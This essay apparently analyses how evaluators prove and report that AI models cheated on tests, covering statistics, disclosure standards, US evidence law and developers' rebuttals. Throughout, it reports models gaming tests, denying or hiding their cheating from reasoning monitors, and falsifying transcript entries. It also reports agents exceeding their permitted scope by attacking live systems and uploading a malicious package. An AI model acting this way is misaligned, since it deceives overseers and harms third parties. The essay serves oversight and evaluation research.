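An evaluator can easily ask a model whether it cheated, but the answers are unreliable. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, they did not consistently acknowledge their attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. METR got a more encouraging result in 2025 when it showed OpenAI's o3 one of the model's own cheating plans and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention. o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted. An admission can support a finding that rests on other evidence, but a denial is only weak evidence that the model did not cheat.

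The chain of thought can also fail to show cheating. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of AISI's cheating cases, because it varies how much reasoning it writes for each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

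An evaluator can usually show that a run was cheating from the agent's actions and the rules, because none of the three evaluators' definitions requires intent. In METR's tests on MALT, access to the chain of thought made little difference to detecting reward hacking, probably because the cheat appears in the agent's code and commands.

The model's reasoning matters if the evaluator also wants to claim that the model knew it was breaking a rule. AISI saw some models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it, which is about as direct as this kind of evidence gets. The value of this evidence depends partly on how the developer trained the model. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating can teach it to cheat less visibly, and it credited OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought.

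### Comparing two models

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI ran each of its five models 475 times. The published percentages imply 60 cheating runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for Claude Mythos Preview, against the 67 for GPT-5.4. A standard test for the difference between two proportions, which treats every run as independent, gives:

| Comparison with GPT-5.4 (67 of 475) | Difference | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
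|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (60 of 475) | 1.5 points | −2.9 to 5.8 points | about 0.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (37 of 475) | 6.3 points | 2.4 to 10.3 points | about 0.002 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models cheated equally often. Two such models would differ by seven runs or more about half the time, so the first comparison gives no reason to rank GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing seven labels would also erase that gap. The second gap would be very unlikely by chance. Five models allow ten such comparisons, and choosing the largest gap afterwards makes a low p-value easier to get. Multiplying the second p-value by ten to correct for this still gives only about 0.02.

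The 475 runs are probably not independent, though. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes an AISI suite of 95 narrow cybersecurity tasks. Since 475 is five times 95, AISI may have run each task five times, although this is only an inference from the numbers. If a task has an obvious loophole, or is impossible to solve honestly, a model may cheat on all five attempts, and those five runs then provide little more information than one.

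Cheating clusters in particular tasks. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs across all HCAST tasks, but in every run on one RE-Bench task. The cheating CAISI found on CVE-Bench was also concentrated in a few tasks.

With five runs per task, clustering multiplies the variance of each model's rate by 1 + 4r, where r is the correlation between runs of the same task. If r is above roughly 0.4, the p-value for the comparison between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview rises past 0.05, the usual cut-off. If r is 1, meaning a model always does the same thing on a given task, the p-value is about 0.16.

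That calculation could be too pessimistic. If both models attempted the same tasks and tended to cheat on the same ones, subtracting one rate from the other cancels part of the variation. Clustering also matters much less for a claim about these particular tasks than for a claim about how the models behave on hacking tasks in general. Settling the question requires the counts for each task, not just the totals.

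AISI resampled its data 1,000 times, each time drawing random tasks and then random runs within them, to measure how much the time horizons in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* varied. The same procedure would work for cheating rates.

The impression a finding gives can also depend on what is counted. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models and found that in 10 runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The result could accurately be reported as 19 actions, 8% of runs, or one task.

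### When the record is unreliable

All of this assumes that the transcript is a true record of the run, which it may not be. In the Hugging Face attack, agents falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, and at least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned only about fooling an automated scorer, never people. Such falsification would tend to hide cheating, so it casts more doubt on a clean result than on a finding that a model cheated.

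Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some had been cut off early. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators reconstructed approximate ones. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they could not collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves.

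Comparing two records in this way is a good general safeguard if the agent could not alter both. An evaluator can go further by keeping the main log outside the agent's working environment and comparing it with network or server records.

The analysis also had problems. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the material, and could check by hand only some of the well over a thousand pages of reports it produced. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents' conduct look more innocent. Because the same model had taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though they noticed no case of this. Dubois and colleagues warn that, even without deception, AI judges sometimes favour their own outputs or those of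 similar models.

Kirgis and colleagues defend AI-assisted review against the objection that the reviewing model may be unreliable too. They argue that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge, because looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. This is fairly convincing for questions such as whether an agent downloaded a walkthrough, where a person can check the cited line in a minute. It is less convincing for the Hugging Face investigation, which had to explain what hundreds of agents were doing and why. An evaluator can reduce the risk of error by using monitors from more than one developer and having people verify every case the finding depends on.

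### What a finding should disclose

CAISI encourages evaluators to share transcripts or, where secrecy prevents that, their test configurations and review methods. Outsiders have made good use of such material. After users of SWE-bench discovered that agents could look up future fixes in the code's history, they went back through published logs to see how far this had affected the leaderboard. Kirgis and colleagues suggest redaction and restricted access for transcripts that an evaluator can't publish in full. Taken together with the sources of error above, this suggests that a finding should disclose:

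- the exact version of the model, which safeguards were active, and the harness, tools, internet access and computing budget it had;
- the full instructions the model received, including any from the harness or the provider;
- the definition of cheating, and whether the count covers attempts or only successes;
- the number of tasks, the runs per task, and the cheating count for each task and model;
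- any tasks that were faulty or impossible to solve;
- how the evaluator selected runs for review, including the monitor's underlying model and instructions;
- the monitor's sensitivity and false positive rate at the setting used, and the runs on which the evaluator measured them;
- how many flagged and unflagged runs people read, what they knew beforehand, and how often they disagreed;
- borderline cases, and how the evaluator classified them;
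- the score with cheating runs counted as failures, dropped, and counted as successes;
- a confidence interval that allows for runs sharing tasks;
- who created and held the transcripts, what is missing from them, and what checks the evaluator made for tampering;
- any part that the developer or the tested model played in the analysis;
- the transcript passages behind each reported case, or a way for independent reviewers to see them.

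## What standard of proof should a finding meet, and would a court admit it?

A cheating finding can lead to a public warning, a corrected score, a lost contract, a fine or an award of damages. How sure the decision-maker should be (the standard of proof) depends on how bad a mistake would be in each case. Suppose H is the harm done by acting on a false finding and M is the harm done by ignoring a true one. Acting then does less harm on average whenever the probability that the finding is true exceeds

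H ÷ (H + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches "preponderance of the evidence", the usual standard in US civil cases, under which a claim must be more likely true than not. If a false warning does a quarter of the harm of a missed one, 20% is enough. If wrongly fining a developer is three times as bad as failing to fine a guilty one, the threshold is 75%.

US law doesn't follow this sliding scale closely. A court would normally apply the preponderance standard to contract disputes, damages and most civil fines. Exceptions include punitive damages in California, which require "clear and convincing" evidence. But the law mostly makes serious consequences harder to obtain by requiring proof of more things, such as fault or causation. No court is involved in a warning or a corrected score, so the evaluator or benchmark operator chooses the standard. A warning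 can rest on fairly weak evidence if the evaluator publishes that evidence and its doubts. A corrected score should probably be more likely right than wrong, and it is easy to reverse.

A flag from the illustrative AI monitor described earlier would exceed the preponderance standard if 5% of runs involved cheating, but would fall far short of it if cheating were as rare as CAISI found on Cybench. A flag alone justifies having a person read the run, but it is a poor basis for penalizing the developer.

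### Two systems for judging people who cheat

The US rules on research misconduct, in Part 93 of eCFR's *Title 42*, cover work supported by the Public Health Service. They wouldn't normally apply to a commercial AI test, but they show how a mature system treats cheating by people. The Department of Health and Human Services last revised them in its *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). A finding requires a significant departure from the research community's accepted practices, and the person must have acted "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly". The institution has to prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, and must give due consideration to credible evidence of honest error.

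These rules would distinguish between the two companies that Terminal-Bench removed from its ranking. OpenBlock's encrypted solutions look intentional, while QuantFlow, which said it had included the test folder by accident, could plead honest error. The rules are much harder to apply to a model that looks up an answer unprompted, because someone would have to decide whether the model knew it was breaking a rule, and the evidence on that is often missing or contradictory.

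Under Part 93, if an accused researcher claims to have records of the questioned work but refuses to provide them, the refusal is evidence of misconduct. A benchmark could adopt a similar rule for a company that disputes a finding but withholds its logs. Part 93's confidentiality provisions also let institutions acknowledge that published data may be unreliable, so they can warn readers before anyone has decided who was at fault.

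Under anti-doping rules, an athlete whose sample contains a prohibited substance has committed a violation regardless of fault. The Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 2*, part of New Zealand's version of the rules, calls this "strict liability" and explains that fault matters when officials decide the consequences. Some other violations, such as tampering, depend on intent. The current international text is the World Anti-Doping Agency's *World Anti-Doping Code* (2021), and a new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to UK Anti-Doping's *The World Anti-Doping Code*.

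Sports officials have to prove a violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of a hearing panel, which considers how serious the allegation is. The Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 3* places this standard above a balance of probability (equivalent to a preponderance of the evidence) and below proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The standard isn't defined as a percentage, so two panels could reasonably apply it differently.

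The anti-doping structure fits better when a model's intent is in dispute. An evaluator can establish from the actions and the rules that a run was cheating, and correct the score, without deciding what the model understood. Evidence of understanding can then count as an aggravating factor. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, agents wrote that what they were doing was out of scope and did it anyway. Whether people at the developer cheated is a separate question, and the research-misconduct test suits it better because a tribunal can investigate people's intentions in the ordinary way.

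Strict liability is only fair if the rules are clear beforehand, though. Athletes can consult a published list of prohibited substances. Some of the models CAISI caught had instructions that didn't prohibit looking up solutions. Those runs should lose their score because they don't measure what the test was meant to measure, but calling them violations would be harsh. Athletes also have far more control over what enters their bodies than a developer has over someone else's test environment, so a developer should be able to rebut a finding by showing that the evaluator's set-up was faulty.

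A preponderance of the evidence seems enough for rescoring a run. Comfortable satisfaction, a higher standard, suits a public statement that a named product cheats, because the statement may drive away the developer's customers and a later correction may not fully undo that harm.

### Is the report hearsay?

No court appears to have ruled on whether an evaluator's report that a model cheated is admissible as evidence, so the likely answer has to come from general rules. Federal agencies mostly don't have to follow the courts' rules of evidence in their own hearings, which means an agency could use a report that is inadmissible at trial.

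If a dispute concerned how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves, relevance would not be much of an obstacle to admitting METR's June 2026 report on the model. Under the U.S. *Federal Rules of Evidence*, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters more or less probable.

Hearsay is a bigger problem. It is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because the other side can't cross-examine a document. METR's report would be hearsay if a customer suing OpenAI offered it to prove that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

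A CAISI report might avoid the problem through Rule 803(8), the hearsay exception for public records. In a civil case, it covers a public office's "factual findings from a legally authorized investigation", unless the opponent shows they are untrustworthy. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988). After a Navy training plane crashed and killed both pilots, their spouses sued the manufacturer, blaming the engine. The manufacturer relied on a Navy investigator's report that the most probable cause was the pilots' failure to keep a proper interval from other aircraft. The spouses objected that this was an opinion, not a factual finding. The Court held that a report's conclusions can also be admissible if they rest on a factual investigation and are trustworthy.

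This helps CAISI because "the model cheated" is a conclusion drawn from a transcript and a set of rules. A judge can also admit only part of a report. In the Navy case, the trial judge admitted the statement about the most probable cause but excluded the investigator's detailed reconstruction of the flight because it was only a "possible scenario". A judge might admit CAISI's account of what an agent did and exclude speculation about the agent's reasons.

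The Court listed four factors to help judge trustworthiness: how timely the investigation was, how skilled the investigator was, whether there was a hearing, and whether the report might be biased because its author expected litigation. CAISI would do well on skill, and its evidence consists of transcripts recorded during the tests. Its reports on cheating were about improving tests, and no lawsuit was expected. But CAISI doesn't hold hearings at which a developer can answer the evidence. A developer could also ask about the reported requests for CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

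It is less certain whether CAISI's tests are a "legally authorized investigation". CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and in mid-2026 its responsibilities had no basis in statute. The Navy investigator had acted on a squadron commander's order, under authority from a Navy legal manual. That suggests an office may not need a statute naming the particular investigation, but the Supreme Court wasn't deciding that point. AISI could argue for the same exception, since the rule refers to "a public office" without requiring an American one. Prosecutors couldn't use the exception to introduce investigative findings against a criminal defendant.

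METR is a private nonprofit, so Rule 803(8) doesn't cover its reports, but the business records exception in Rule 803(6) extends to nonprofit organisations and to recorded opinions. The record must be made as a regular practice, at or near the time of the event, by someone with knowledge of it or from information that person provided. METR's routine logs could meet this test fairly easily, but a report written afterwards to analyse one model is a weaker candidate.

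A party who wants to rely on METR's conclusions would therefore do better to call a METR researcher as a witness. A court might still admit the report if the researcher's testimony contradicted it. Rule 801 has long allowed a witness's earlier inconsistent statement as proof of what it asserts only if the witness made it under penalty of perjury, which rules out an ordinary published report. The U.S. Supreme Court has ordered an amendment to the rule, effective 1 December 2026, and the rulemakers had proposed dropping that requirement.

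A party could also offer the report to show what OpenAI knew, which requires no hearsay exception because the report's truth doesn't matter for that purpose. METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the post, which is good evidence that the company knew of the alleged cheating by the time METR published.

A claimant might also argue that OpenAI adopted the report by approving it, since a statement that a party has adopted isn't hearsay when offered against that party. This argument looks weak because METR describes an informal understanding that the review was for confidentiality and intellectual property and did not cover conclusions about safety. OpenAI's own publications are much easier to use against it. For example, its technical report on the Hugging Face attack is a statement about its own conduct. OpenAI couldn't use the same rule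 to introduce its reassuring statements on its own behalf.

A party that quotes METR should expect the other side to quote the passages it left out. In the Navy case, the Supreme Court also held that the trial judge was wrong to stop a witness from giving the context of a letter that the other side had quoted selectively. If a claimant quotes METR's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest it had seen in a public model on that harness, OpenAI can quote METR's warning that prompts and task wording influence such rates.

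### Would a METR researcher pass as an expert?

Rule 702 governs expert testimony in federal courts. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges a flexible list of factors to consider, including whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

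A judge would apply these tests to each opinion separately, and METR's report contains several:

| Claim about GPT-5.6 Sol | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It cheated on particular tasks | METR describes concrete acts, such as extracting hidden source code, and states its definition | The report includes no task instructions or transcripts |
| METR detected more cheating than in any other public model on the same harness | The comparison holds the harness constant | The report gives no count of cheating runs and no error rate for detecting them |
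| Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours | METR followed its standard method | METR does not consider the number robust |
| It concealed misbehaviour | Some of the evidence came from OpenAI itself | METR relied partly on incidents that OpenAI described to it |
| It would not enable fully automated AI research | METR also considered the long-term trend in capabilities | METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI |

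The strongest claim is that the model cheated on particular tasks. A researcher could show the judge the instructions, the command that extracted the source code, and the answer the model then submitted. This evidence involves little statistics and requires no opinion about the model's state of mind.

The unpublished material is a real weakness, but it can be fixed. Evaluators have a good reason to keep test tasks private, since future models could otherwise be trained on them. Under Rule 703, an expert may rely on inadmissible material if experts in the field would reasonably do so. But under Rule 705, the other side can require the expert to disclose the underlying facts or data on cross-examination. An evaluator who won't show the logs even to the opposing experts will have trouble demonstrating "sufficient facts or data". A court can restrict who sees the material, though whether a confidentiality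 agreement allows disclosure is a separate matter. The judge could also appoint an independent expert under Rule 706 to read the transcripts, which might suit a case where both sides' experts have ties to the AI industry.

Transcripts of a few clear cases wouldn't be enough to support the comparison with other models. OpenAI's lawyers would ask how many runs METR flagged, how many of those a person read, and whether METR searched as hard for cheating by the older models. Without the answers, a judge couldn't assess the error rate. The lawyers would probably also point out that METR, AISI and CAISI define cheating differently, so the field has no generally accepted definition. That objection would be weaker if the researcher applied one written definition consistently and the conduct met all three organizations' definitions.

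The time horizon is the weakest evidence. In California state courts, the main authority on expert evidence is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*, a 2012 state Supreme Court decision. Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, claimed lost profits of between $200 million and over $1 billion, depending on which of the industry's leading companies the jury thought it would have resembled. The court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the expert's testimony as speculative. It held that judges must exclude expert opinions that are speculative, that rest on material an expert could not reasonably rely on, or that the expert's material doesn't support.

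METR's estimates range from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how one treats the cheating runs, a far wider range than Sargon's. An expert who presented any one of them as the model's true ability would be open to challenge under *Sargon* and Rule 702. The range is still good evidence for the narrower claim that cheating had made the measurement unreliable. METR makes that claim itself, so its candour would help the researcher's credibility.

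OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. This gives a reader some reason to discount the reassuring conclusion about automated research, which the company had little reason to block. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the unfavourable findings, which METR published despite the review. METR also states that it changed no conclusions in response to the review.

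Even a reliable cheating rate would not prove that the model cheated on a given occasion. AISI's monitor flagged 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs. If the same rate held for a customer's work, which it may not, each result would have about a one in eight chance of involving cheating, well short of a preponderance of the evidence. The customer would need the log of their own run. The rules of evidence generally forbid using a person's character to prove how they acted on a particular occasion. A model isn't a person, so that ban doesn't clearly apply, but under Rule 403 a judge can exclude evidence if its risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. A jury could easily take "cheated" to mean "defrauded", and a developer might ask the judge to require a more neutral word.

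### Authenticating the transcripts

Rule 901 requires the party offering a transcript to produce only enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim it is. A METR engineer could provide that evidence by testifying about how the harness recorded the run. Rule 902(13) can make this testimony unnecessary, because it lets a qualified person certify a record generated by an electronic process.

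Passing this test doesn't make the contents reliable. An agent transcript may be a genuine copy of what the harness saved and still contain false entries that the agent wrote. Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction between authentication and reliability by referring to a process that "produces an accurate result", and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a *Texas Law Review* essay, discusses the criticism that the rule confuses the two.

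A draft rule on deepfakes could make such logs harder to admit. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, is holding a possible Rule 901(c) in reserve. An opponent would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI had fabricated an item "in whole or in part". The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee had faked videos and recordings in mind, but the wording might also cover the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack in which agents had falsified entries. An evaluator with a second log that the agent could not alter could meet the higher standard fairly easily.

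If a case involves thousands of transcripts, a party can offer a summary or table in their place under Rule 1006, but it must give the other side a chance to examine the originals. An evaluator who wants a court to admit a cheating rate therefore has to preserve every run it counted, including those in which the model didn't cheat.

### Proposed Rule 707 and the AI monitor

METR and CAISI both use AI monitors to find suspicious runs. A monitor's output resembles an expert opinion, as when CAISI's reviewer models rate their confidence that a run was cheating at 8 out of 10. If a human expert relies on that rating, the expert must show under Rule 702 that the monitor is reliable. CAISI has people validate each successful case before reporting it, which would make this easier because the expert could defend the human reading and use the monitor only to explain how CAISI found the run.

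The rules are less clear if someone offers the rating without an expert. The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin argues that no evidence rule squarely stops an ordinary witness from repeating what an AI system concluded, according to the abstract of his forthcoming article (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). The hearsay rule doesn't stop this, because it applies only to statements by a person.

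Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The version published in August 2025 would have applied the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Most commenters found that term too broad. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now, but revised the draft. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its output. In exceptional circumstances other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

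Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The revised draft would need another round of public comment. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated that any version was more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the drafts on AI output and deepfakes are necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a paper from the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

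People also disagree about whether parties are already offering AI evidence without an expert. One witness, whose testimony U.S. Courts (2026) published, had found no case by January 2026 in which anyone tried to do this with a generative AI system's conclusions. Other commentators, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the committee that it was already happening, especially in criminal cases. Both could be right, because the witness's claim was about generative AI, while the committee's examples include older kinds of AI such as facial recognition.

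Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. This would affect cheating cases more than Rule 707 would, because it could cover the tested model's chain of thought as well as the monitor's verdict. At present, a model's written plan to read the hidden tests isn't hearsay, because no person made the statement. Under Bellin's approach, it would need a hearsay exception to be admitted. The existing exception for a speaker's statements of their current intent or plan could fit quite well, if a court were willing to treat a model as having plans. That exception would not cover a model's later account of what it had done, which is also less reliable evidence.

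Under the draft note to Rule 707, a court deciding whether an AI system's output is reliable enough to admit would consider whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated the system. A finding like METR's could therefore also come up in a case that has nothing to do with AI testing, if one party offers a model's analysis as evidence and the other points out that the model has a record of faking its results.

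## How do developers contest a finding?

A developer will usually find it hard to deny that its model did what a transcript shows, and easier to dispute why the model did it, how often it would do it elsewhere, or whether it matters. Public replies from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly dispute these points. Google and the Chinese developers have had fewer findings to answer, because most of the findings by METR, AISI and CAISI that name a product concern OpenAI and Anthropic.

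### Conceding the facts, disputing the meaning

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeats METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, and doesn't dispute it. OpenAI suggests the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training meant to make the model more persistent, which can lead it to pursue a task in ways the test doesn't permit. OpenAI's own experiments were consistent with this, and OpenAI had seen the model cheat on tasks and fabricate research results.

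OpenAI adds that the absolute rates are low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the rate of serious misbehaviour at about 0.25%, or one coding task in 400. OpenAI had the model continue real internal coding sessions while an AI monitor checked for acts such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor judged only one turn per session, so the risk over a long task could be higher. The figure also leaves out milder behaviour, such as overstating success. It is therefore compatible with AISI's much higher rate of attempted cheating.

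METR strengthened OpenAI's position by calling its detection of the misbehaviour reassuring, but that doesn't repair the spoiled measurement.

The system card also shows that comparisons between models can be unstable. It gives AISI's cheating rates as 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15% for GPT-5.5, whereas in AISI's July study GPT-5.6 Sol had the higher rate. Different samples, model snapshots or monitor versions could explain the reversal. A developer could fairly object to ranking the two models on either pair of numbers.

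Anthropic at first disputed what some incidents meant, then largely gave up the argument. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a reading that *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* disputed. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* conceded a security failure and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In a fuller assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

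Anthropic discovered these incidents itself, and the prompts didn't state which systems were in scope, so the incidents are not typical cheating findings. They are still useful here because Anthropic ran an experiment to test its own excuse.

### Do the usual objections hold up?

A developer can object that the rules were ambiguous. This can answer a charge of disobedience, as with some of CAISI's Cybench cases, but it doesn't make the score valid. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking, then downloaded and decrypted all 1,266 answers. The Decoder described this as "not an alignment failure". Anthropic still blocked the leaks it had identified and reran the affected problems. Eight of 11 answers were still correct, and the other three successes had to be removed from the score regardless of what the model had understood.

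OpenAI would find it especially hard to raise this objection, because its system card already lists "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited" as a source of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers can also blame the prompt or the harness, and METR concedes that both can affect cheating rates. Several experiments support this:

- *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play games under three levels of instruction. Rule-breaking fell in every model as the instructions became stricter, though less than the researchers had expected.
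- *CheatBench* (2026) changed one sentence of a chess task. The original asked agents to beat the best chess programs, and the replacement asked them to demonstrate their ability against other players. Cheating fell sharply.
- *BAITBENCH* (2026) removed four explicit bans from a task in which agents train a small model, and observed two cases of cheating. Adding a single instruction to log experiments eliminated explicit cheating, but only three runs tested this.

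These results can hurt a developer as well as help it. Customers rarely list every forbidden shortcut, and *CheatBench* warns that tests with explicit bans may underestimate cheating in ordinary use. Reminders don't always reduce cheating, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when the prompt told it to submit its own work.

If the task was impossible, the model had no honest way to pass, but it could still have reported the problem. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used programming problems in which one visible test expects a wrong answer, so every correct solution fails it. The instructions told agents not to modify or bypass tests, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Impossibility doesn't excuse cheating under that design, but it is a better excuse when the evaluator broke the task by accident and gave the model no way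 to abort.

Anthropic tested the misconfiguration excuse by editing transcripts and having the models continue from chosen points. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. When Anthropic added stronger evidence at one point that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it still acted outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time. Only an unambiguous notice reliably stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it lacked authorisation. The configuration error is therefore a better excuse for Opus 4.7 than for Mythos 5, although Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models and had to simulate some responses from outside systems.

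Developers can also object that the test doesn't resemble real use. OpenAI has some evidence for this. In simulations of real traffic, GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever reasoned about how it would be graded, but it did so significantly more in some tests, particularly impossible coding tasks. A high cheating rate on such tasks may therefore overstate how often customers will see cheating. The objection limits what customers can infer from that rate, but it doesn't show that the test score was valid.

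A developer may also say that the evaluator tested a different version from the one on sale. METR had access to both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" variant, so evaluators need to specify which version produced each result. A product's name may not identify a fixed version. OpenAI takes its comparison figures for older models from recent snapshots, and warns that they may differ from the figures it published at launch.

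Finally, the developer may have fixed the problem. In a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but the problem remains. A complete fix would justify dating the finding clearly and adding a note about the newer model, but it wouldn't make the original finding false.

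### What a rerun can settle

Under anti-doping rules, an athlete can ask the laboratory to test a second portion of the same sample. The equivalent here is for someone else to read the same transcript, which can settle whether the model cheated on that occasion. A rerun produces new evidence about how often the model cheats and what causes it. It should change only the thing the developer complains about:

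| Objection | What the rerun changes | Result that would support the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The rules were ambiguous | Adds an explicit rule | Cheating almost disappears |
| The prompt or harness provoked it | Uses neutral wording or the developer's own harness | Cheating falls sharply |
| The task was impossible or misconfigured | Repairs the task, or lets the model report that it can't be done | The model solves it honestly or reports the fault |
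| The test doesn't resemble real use | Uses tasks sampled from customers' work | The rate is much lower |
| The evaluator tested the wrong version | Uses the version on sale, with its normal safeguards | The rate is much lower |
| The developer has fixed it | Runs the new version on the old tasks and on unseen ones | The rate is low on both |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, one obvious rerun would use OpenAI's Codex harness. METR measured the model's record cheating rate on METR's own ReAct harness, but OpenAI had also given METR a guide to setting up Codex. If the model cheated equally often in both harnesses, OpenAI would have little reason to blame ReAct.

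Small reruns are weak evidence for contesting a finding. Suppose OpenAI claimed that clearer instructions would halve the 12.6% rate AISI found. Detecting a drop that large with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 335 independent runs under each set of instructions. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.4 between them, it would take about 870, though using the same tasks in both conditions would reduce that number. A drop as large as the one Kouremetis found, from 33.0% to 8.5%, would take only about 40 independent runs per condition.

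The developer and the evaluator should agree beforehand on the tasks, the definition of cheating, the number of runs and what result would change the finding. Otherwise, either side can keep adjusting the prompt until it gets the result it wants. The timing of the new rule matters too. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its scope immediately before it acted, the model stopped 90% of the time, but a reminder three turns earlier stopped it only 40% of the time. A rerun that repeats the rule at every step would therefore show little about how the model behaves for a customer who states it once.

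### The ARC-AGI-3 dispute

OpenAI's best-documented challenge to a test concerned low scores, not cheating. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules an AI agent has to work out for itself. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind it, had given GPT-5.6 Sol an official score of 7.8%.

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* blamed the model's low score on the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argued that tests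 comparing models should use the settings that best match real use.

ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness to treat all companies alike. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that testers could not use harnesses built for the benchmark, but could use general settings available to every customer if they reported the settings and the cost. Chollet accepted that using different settings for different companies might not treat them equally.

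ARC Prize eventually decided to publish results from two kinds of harness. The standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the other measures what a model can do with its maker's tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's best score as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features. The gap was larger at low reasoning effort, where the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

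A dispute over cheating could end the same way, with two labelled rates. But OpenAI could make its case quickly because the harness was open source and some of the games were public. A developer contesting a finding on secret tasks has to rely on the evaluator for the evidence and usually for the rerun.

### Could a developer sue the evaluator?

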